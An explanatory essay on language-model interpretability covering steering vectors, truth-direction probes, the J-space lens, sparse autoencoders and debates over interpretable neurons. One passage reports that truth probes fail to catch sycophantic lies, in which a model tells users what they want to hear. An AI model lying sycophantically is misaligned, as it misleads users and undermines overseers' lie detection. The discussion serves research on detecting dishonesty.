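For most of what a language model does, researchers have no formula like the angle-addition identities to look for, so they have tended to study one concept at a time, such as truth or a mood. They look for a direction in the activations that tracks the concept, then shift the activations along that direction and check whether the output changes.

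### One concept, one direction

The idea behind this work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in activation space. If $v$ has length 1, the strength of the concept in an activation vector $x$ is the dot product $v \cdot x$, and adding $\alpha$ times $v$ raises that strength by exactly $\alpha$:

$$v \cdot (x + \alpha v) = v \cdot x + \alpha.$$

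Adding a concept's direction to a model's activations should change its behaviour to match, so adding the direction for anger should make its answers angrier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all of them are. Steering needs only the weak hypothesis, provided the concept being steered is one of those linear features.

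The quickest way to find $v$ is to average the activations of examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two averages, the direction, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) scales to length 1, is

$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}.$$

The other common way is to train a linear probe and use its weights $w$. The two can disagree. Suppose a layer has only three numbers and four statements produce these activations:

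| Statement | Activation | Score from difference of means | Score from probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Two plus two is four | (−1, −2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 2, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Two plus two is five | (−3, −2, 1) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements have a mean of (1, 0, 1) and the false ones (−1, 0, 1). The difference is (2, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) once scaled to length 1. The true sum scores lower along this direction than the false claim about Paris, because the first number reflects topic as well as truth. A linear probe trained on the four statements learns weights proportional to (1, −1, 0). The second number reflects only topic, so subtracting it from the first leaves truth, and the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

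The difference of means works better for changing the activation. Adding (2, 0, 0) to "Paris is in Japan" gives (3, 2, 1), the activation for "Paris is in France". Adding the probe's weights gives (2, 1, 1). The probe classifies this activation as true, but the activation matches none of the four statements, and the model might never produce it on its own.

Researchers have tried to bring probing and steering into one geometry. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "causal inner product" that does this by measuring angles differently from the ordinary dot product. The ordinary dot product is also a choice, because stretching one axis of the activation space and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate would change the angles between directions without changing the outputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family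 of linear representation hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### Directions for truth

Truth has had more attention than most concepts, partly because a reliable direction for it might reveal when a model's answer is false. But people can't label the statements they are unable to judge, which are the ones where such a direction would be most useful. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations $x^+$ and $x^-$. They also subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the word "yes". Then they trained a probe $p$ to minimise

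$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly.

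That formula has no term for truth, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, a probe that tracks it can reach a loss of zero. In one experiment, they added "banana" or "shed" at random to each question, using the same word in the versions for both answers. The probe often sorted the questions by that word instead of by the right answer. It could satisfy both terms of the formula by favouring "yes" after one word and "no" after the other. In another experiment, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe often tracked her opinion instead of the right answer. The method finds a prominent feature that lets a probe give consistent and confident answers, but that feature may not be truth.

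Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), used simple, labeled statements, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. They found linear directions that separated true statements from false ones in Meta's Llama 2 models, and adding such a direction to a model's activations could make it treat a false statement as true. As in the three-number example, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements gave a direction that affected the outputs more than one taken from a trained probe's weights.

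The best evidence that these directions represent something general is that they transfer between topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements and tested them on translations of Spanish words. The probes were 97 per cent accurate on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with a classifier that received only the wording of the statements and found that the classifier scored 49 per cent, close to chance.

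Training on "larger than" statements alone gave a very different result. When tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier got every answer wrong, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7 per cent of the time, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model was right 55 per cent of the time. A probe would fail this way if it had learned "the first number is larger" instead of "the statement is true". Training on both kinds of statement rules out that shortcut, but researchers can only rule out shortcuts they have thought of.

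Later experiments tested harder kinds of transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five types of true and false statement, and each probe worked well on the other four types. The same probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and lies in situations where the usual expectations about honesty are reversed. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a more general direction exists, but that probe might still miss kinds of lie that were not in its training data.

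Transfer also depends on what the model has been asked to do. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on arithmetic and tested them on factual statements, measuring how often a true statement scored higher than a false one. With no instructions, a probe trained on one arithmetic task reached 0.96 on this measure, but a probe trained on another transferred only weakly. When the prompts told the model to judge whether the statements were true, the two probes reached 1.0 and 0.96. On harder tasks, the activations for true and false statements remained hard to separate even with instructions.

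### Truth or what people would say

A direction for "true" and a direction for "what people would say" classify ordinary training statements the same way, because people rarely make false claims such as "Paris is in Japan." A probe trained on such statements could learn either direction or a mixture of the two.

The consistency condition in Burns's method doesn't distinguish truth from popular opinion either. For the popular belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains, a probe for truth might give "yes" a probability of 0.1 and "no" 0.9, and a probe for popular opinion might give the reverse. Both probes have a loss of 0.01, because people who accept a claim usually reject its negation.

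To tell whether a probe detects truth or popular opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ, such as common misconceptions. The test works only if the model has not learned those misconceptions. If it has, a probe that correctly detects what the model represents as true will match popular opinion, and researchers could mistake it for a probe of popular opinion.

A truth probe might also be tracking what the model is about to say rather than what it represents as true. Sycophantic lies help test this, because in them the two differ. Ordinary truth probes fail on these lies, which suggests that they may be tracking the output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the probes transferred to sycophancy substantially better in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The later training seems to have moved sycophantic lies into a different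 part of the activation space, so a probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

If a model obeys its instructions in every training example, truth and obedience can coincide perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies this overlap, trained probes to detect the instruction itself from four wordings and tested them on a fifth. Probes in layers 24 and 32 worked on the new wording, but those in earlier layers had learned the particular wordings. Someone who tested only the earlier layers could conclude that the model had no general representation of the instruction.

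### A test of 512 concepts

Most work of this kind covers a handful of concepts. In February 2026, *Science* published a much larger test by a team from MIT, the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Pennsylvania, as MIT News reported. It covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts in various subjects, lovers of particular places, and personas such as Einstein.

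The team described its method in an earlier preprint, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025). To find a concept vector, the researchers collect prompts that ask for thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts begin with a sentence that activates the concept, for example an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The researchers then train a Recursive Feature Machine to distinguish the two halves using the model's activations.

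The machine first fits a flexible, non-linear predictor $f$. For each of the $n$ examples, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

The next predictor uses $M$ to give more weight to the directions that affected the previous predictor's output. After several rounds, the researchers take the leading eigenvector of $M$, the direction with the most influence on the predictions, as the concept vector. So although the predictor may be non-linear, steering still means adding a fixed vector to the activations, which the researchers did at every token and in nearly every layer.

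The same technique can detect concepts. On HaluEval, a collection of answers with and without invented content, Beaglehole and colleagues combined readings from all layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reached 93.8 per cent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked to judge the same texts, reached 65.2 per cent. But an ordinary linear probe on the best single layer reached 92.8 per cent, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o came from access to Llama's activations. On FAVA, another hallucination test, the method scored 68.4 per cent and GPT-4o 66.9.

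The researchers scored steering by asking the steered model five questions for each concept and having GPT-4o judge whether each answer fitted the concept. They tried several steering strengths and kept the best result for each question. With six strengths, as on the 8-billion-parameter model, if each answer had a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, at least one of the six would pass 47 per cent of the time. Luck can't explain much of the success with fears, because some badly chosen vectors scored below 10 per cent under the same rule. The score doesn't measure damage to the model's other abilities, though, and *SteeringControl* (2025) found that steering one behaviour can alter others, and that success depends on the combination of method and model.

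Beaglehole and colleagues found that the larger of their three Llama models were easier to steer, and that concept vectors extracted from English prompts also worked in other languages. This transfer is good evidence that the vectors encode more than English words. They may still encode the instruction to adopt a persona as well as the fear or mood itself, because the training prompts contain both.

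*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026), a follow-up with the same 512 concepts, showed how much the results depend on technical choices. All the prompts end with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. The original study took its activations from the third token. The follow-up tried all four on the 8-billion-parameter model, and also tried using, at each layer, whichever token attended most to the sentence that activated the concept.

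| Concept class | First token | Third token (original study) | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The choice of token mattered far more than the algorithm. With tokens chosen by attention, a difference of means scored 74.4 per cent, 3.8 points below the Recursive Feature Machine. Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of each prompt's attention to the activating sentence, which raised the Recursive Feature Machine's average to 94.8 per cent. Using only the third token would have yielded almost no usable directions for fears, so a failure to steer is poor evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept.

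### Circles, curves and magnitudes

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. By intervening on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers showed that these models used them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

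If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, adding a fixed steering vector can't move every day forward by two. On a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day another 51.4 degrees round, the vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Friday should give Sunday, but the result is closest in angle to Thursday and lies 2.19 from the centre, well off the circle. Rotating by 102.9 degrees works for every day. The circle still lies in a plane within the activation space, so a linear method can find it if the researcher looks for two dimensions together.

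Gurnee and colleagues described a more complicated shape in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires counting the characters in the current line. The model represents these counts along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Nearby counts have similar vectors, but the curve separates them more than a straight line of the same overall extent would. Attention heads, the units within an attention block, rotate this curve relative to another that represents the line width, and the alignment between the two indicates how much room is left on the line.

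*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that no set of separate directions can describe. The paper trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols, and some small networks stored the symbols at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. In a simplified version with two symbols, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 or −1, the network stores the single number $10a + b$, which can be −11, −9, 9 or 11. The sign gives $a$, but $b$ alternates between −1 and 1 along the line, so no single threshold can separate its two values. To read $b$, the network has to work out $a$ first and subtract $10a$.

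These tiny networks are counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but nobody has shown that large language models use such a code widely. A more flexible probe could read codes like this, but its results would be ambiguous in the same way as those from the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

### Words a model is ready to say

Probes and concept vectors start from concepts that researchers have chosen. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the model's vocabulary and looks for the internal directions that would make the model more likely to say each word, immediately or later. The Anthropic researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

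Suppose someone nudges the residual stream in a middle layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the final vector at this position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much. For a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general readiness to say a word with the needs of that particular text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over many pairs of positions $t$ and $t' \geq t$:

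$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To read an activation, the researchers apply both matrices to it and list the highest-scoring tokens, a method they call the Jacobian lens.

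There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions may span the whole activation space. The J-space is smaller because only a limited number of directions can be combined. It consists of the points that can be written as a sum of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The part of an activation that belongs to the J-space is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation.

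When given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" token directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6. If those strengths were the first two entries of (5, 1, 7), for example, the swap would produce (1, 5, 7). On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

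One objection is that the direction for "spider" may already contain some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers compared swapping intermediate concepts with swapping answers, and found that the intermediate swaps took effect in earlier layers. They also swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each one for China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the directions for number words may not match the representations it uses.

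Gurnee and colleagues also built vectors for the hidden concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a J-space part, which held only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part fixed, the rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore come from later layers recovering the concept and writing it back into the J-space.

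### Outside the J-space

The J-space explains at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations in the layers where it is active. Most of the features found by sparse autoencoders, which don't use the lens, also lie outside the J-space, and many of these relate to syntax and bookkeeping.

The researchers tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. This barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a given text. Accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell to nearly zero when the removal covered the widest range of layers, and performance on translation and summarising dropped well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model could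 write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

The boundary depends on the task as well as on the concept. The model can use a count without making it available to report. In text with fixed-width lines, it breaks lines at about the right column, but no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the break. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

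Some of these properties follow from how the researchers defined the J-space. They chose its directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to affect what the model says about its thoughts. Their role in unspoken reasoning is more informative. The basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Those layers may not yet represent anything the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to detect it.

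The researchers found separate evidence of a change at about the same depth when they gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a few contents available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work was still changing as they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the larger experiments used Anthropic's Claude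 models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine.

### How the network itself uses a concept

One of the J-space experiments shows that the direction for a readable concept can matter for some tasks and not others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. A probe for "Spanish" would probably succeed in all these tasks, and its accuracy would not reveal that only some of them depended on the direction.

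Similarly, steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally uses that direction when it chooses a word. Researchers often add a vector at every position and in nearly every layer, and increase its strength until the answers start to degrade. Ordinary activations may never reach such values. Even a successful intervention may work indirectly, as when swaps outside the J-space took effect mainly because later layers wrote the concept back into it.

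A vector also doesn't show how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider", or which attention heads and neurons then turned "spider" into "8". Even a probe that detects only truth doesn't show whether the model compared the claim about Paris with a stored fact or recognised a familiar sentence.

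## Surveys of neurons and learned features

The studies in the last section started with a concept and looked for it in a network. Other researchers start with the network's parts, examine what each responds to, and try to build an inventory of everything the network represents. How much they can identify depends largely on what they count as a part. After 2020, much of the field abandoned single neurons for the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, but some researchers returned to neurons in 2026.

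### From neurons to dictionaries

Neurons are the obvious parts to survey first because they come with the network, so every researcher starts from the same list. That list looks much less useful when one InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, because its activity alone doesn't show which of these was in the image. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread its representation of a car over neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They thought the network stored the representation there for later layers to recover.

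This fitted the superposition hypothesis, which holds that large networks store more features than they have neurons, as the toy models of 2022 did. If that is right, a list of neurons can't also be a list of concepts, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find the overlapping directions that represent features. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition for lay readers.

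Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored the model's neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The dictionary's entries were easier to interpret, and one appeared to represent God. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* says it is important that such a dictionary can surprise its users.

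### Problems with the dictionaries

Confidence in these inventories soon fell. A later Astral Codex Ten post, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, recalls that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, the feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion.

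The sparsity penalty causes some of the trouble. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a dog activates both with strength 1. A dictionary with one entry for each direction reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A second dictionary keeps the "animal" entry but replaces "dog" with an entry pointing halfway between the two directions. That entry alone, with a strength of 1.41, also reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" entry responds to cats and horses but never to dogs. Researchers call this absorption, and it means that anyone who used the "animal" entry to find texts about animals would miss every text about a dog.

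Features can also split in a larger dictionary, which might replace "dog" with separate entries for poodles, terriers and other breeds, leaving no entry for dogs in general. The researcher chooses how many entries a dictionary has, so that number can't be used to count the network's concepts. Two training runs may also produce different dictionaries, because quite different sets of entries can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

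Researchers have found readable features in networks with random weights. Similar texts produce similar activations even in these untrained networks, so an autoencoder can find an entry that responds to one word or topic. A readable entry may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Flexible alignment maps have the same problem, since untrained language models scored perfectly with them. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control for both methods.

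The entries also don't capture all of each activation, which is why GPT-4 lost so much accuracy when reconstructions replaced its activations. Even a survey that correctly named all 16 million entries in that dictionary would miss the information that the network uses but the reconstructions omit.

Dictionaries also did poorly in practical comparisons. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported disappointing results when it compared autoencoder features with simple probes. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, on which autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. Comparisons with probes are hard for autoencoders, because only the probe is trained on the concept being tested. Losing to a probe doesn't prove that a dictionary's entries are wrong, but a dictionary should contain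 the concepts people need to look up, and these often had no entry as good as a probe's direction.

### The cat and car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who found the car circuit, later decided that he had misread it. On 15 October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study most neurons directly, without untangling them first. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products.

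He begins with the cat and car neuron. When he looked again at the images that activate it, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the nose of a bullet train also activates the neuron and that round shapes inhibit it.

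The extra cases matter because people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The description "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table, which "cat or car" does not. A complete account would also have to cover the cat legs in the original description. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

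Cammarata says of the car circuit that no later neuron recovers information about the car from the dog neurons, so the network gains nothing by storing it there. He has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no published examples.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new network's last layer were. Because the two networks were the same size, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were so hard to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broad neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular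 kinds.

This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, and it doesn't contradict the toy models. The features in those models were unrelated, and training rewarded the network for recovering each one separately. An image classifier with too few neurons can instead treat two kinds of car alike and lose little accuracy. The toy models proved that a network can pack unrelated features together, but whether a real network does so depends on how much worse it would perform if it merged related features instead.

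Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to another process, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to related inputs, then to inputs related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. He found a similar case in a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also led back to "pr" when translated.

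Researchers can test this explanation by saving copies of a network throughout training. Under recursive generalization, each new response in a neuron should grow out of an earlier one, whereas superposition would allow unrelated responses. Cammarata says that new responses grew out of earlier ones everywhere he looked, including in the neurons of the original InceptionV1 design that are hardest to interpret. But a person has to judge whether two responses are related, and someone looking for a connection will sometimes find one that plays no part in the network's computation.

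### Counting neurons with one job

Cammarata's figures for language models are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half the variation in their neuron's activation. Cammarata now estimates from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70 per cent of those in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. He also surveyed Qwen3-32B, a newer open model.

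| Survey | Units | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons | A short explanation captures over half the variation | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The first two rows describe the same network, so the neurons can't have become clearer between the surveys. Better tools account for some of the increase, but the standard also changed. A neuron that has one obvious meaning when it fires strongly, but weak activations that no short explanation predicts, would pass in 2026 and could fail in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns on his Substack, thezvi, against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like comparison. The random choice of the 500 neurons matters much less, since it adds an uncertainty of only about four points either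 way.

The last row counts poles instead of neurons. In Qwen models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of its input $x$ and multiplies them, after passing the first through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

If the first sum is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is 5.7; if the second is −2, the activation is −5.7. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and each can occur on a different kind of text. A neuron that responds to one kind of text at each pole counts as two clean poles, even though it responds to two kinds of text overall. If the 10 per cent of poles that are not clean were scattered at random, about 19 per cent of neurons would have at least one of them.

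Of those other poles, Cammarata estimates that about 7 per cent of the total have two related functions and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figures also depend on what counts as one function, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together.

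The tools can also make a neuron seem less interpretable than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool examined only the text before each activation and so missed the connection. Cammarata studied smaller sets of neurons more closely and estimates that closer to 97 per cent of them are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He asks readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

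### Testing descriptions of neurons

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward block into many small networks called experts and runs only a few of them on each token.

They first tested how much weak activations matter, because people usually label a neuron from its strong ones. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

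That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would mean examining far more neurons.

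Tigges and colleagues then looked for a better way to count a neuron's functions. A neuron may serve the same function in texts on different subjects, so they traced which earlier neurons drove it in each context and how later neurons used its output. They called each set of connections a subcircuit and grouped similar subcircuits into modes. One neuron, for example, mostly relates to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

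This is better than asking whether the texts seem related, because a mode depends on how the network uses the neuron. But the method might sort almost anything into a few tidy groups, so the paper includes random directions as a baseline. If random directions had modes as few and as clear as those of neurons, the modes would be no reason to prefer neurons as units.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in four ways. In the detection test, another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95 per cent accurate when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random texts. Random texts are fairly easy to rule out, since hardly any mention Colorado. The result is also weak evidence that the model could find rare activations in ordinary text. Suppose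 a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages and the model is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would find 95 of the 100 but also flag 4,995 others, so the neuron would fire in only about one of every 54 flagged passages.

The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, then used the neuron's description to simulate its activation on each token. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the error by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could remove 0.008 of that, a score of 73 per cent would mean removing about 0.006. The figure covers only strong activations. It also measures one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show how well the model would work if simulations replaced all its neurons at once, when the errors could add up.

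Another test, mode classification, involved telling a neuron's modes apart. In the last test, input synthesis, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. It would be hard to write such text from a description that missed what activates the neuron, but even a good description could leave out other texts that activate it.

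Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons more useful than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as the entries of sparse autoencoders. If that holds generally, learned dictionaries lose one of their main advantages over neurons. Neurons also avoid reconstruction error because they are part of the network.

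### Nanda, Hilton and Potts

Cammarata's essay excited some readers, including people at OpenAI, but several interpretability researchers were unconvinced. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

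Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Both remarks appear in a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

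All three were responding to the October essay. The companion paper partly answers Potts's complaint, since it contains measurements that other people can repeat, as inneratom-ai has already begun to do. It also partly answers Nanda's, because modes give a stricter definition of a neuron's job. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because the two measure different things. Someone could give most neurons a rough label and still be able to explain almost nothing the model does with them.

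Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far. In the same *MIT Technology Review* article, he described the news as limited and not a full solution, and acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Polysemanticity and superposition are different, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, and either can occur without the other. Even if every neuron represented a single feature, superposition might still exist elsewhere in the network. The adding network that mixed $p$ and $c$ across two neurons, on the other hand, did not need superposition because it stored two variables in two dimensions, yet neither neuron represented a single variable.

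GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles in that space, so most neurons' output directions must overlap with others, however clear each neuron's function is. This overlap doesn't prove that the model stores more than 1,600 separate features, since many neurons may contribute to the same one, but it leaves little reason to expect the stream to divide cleanly into features.

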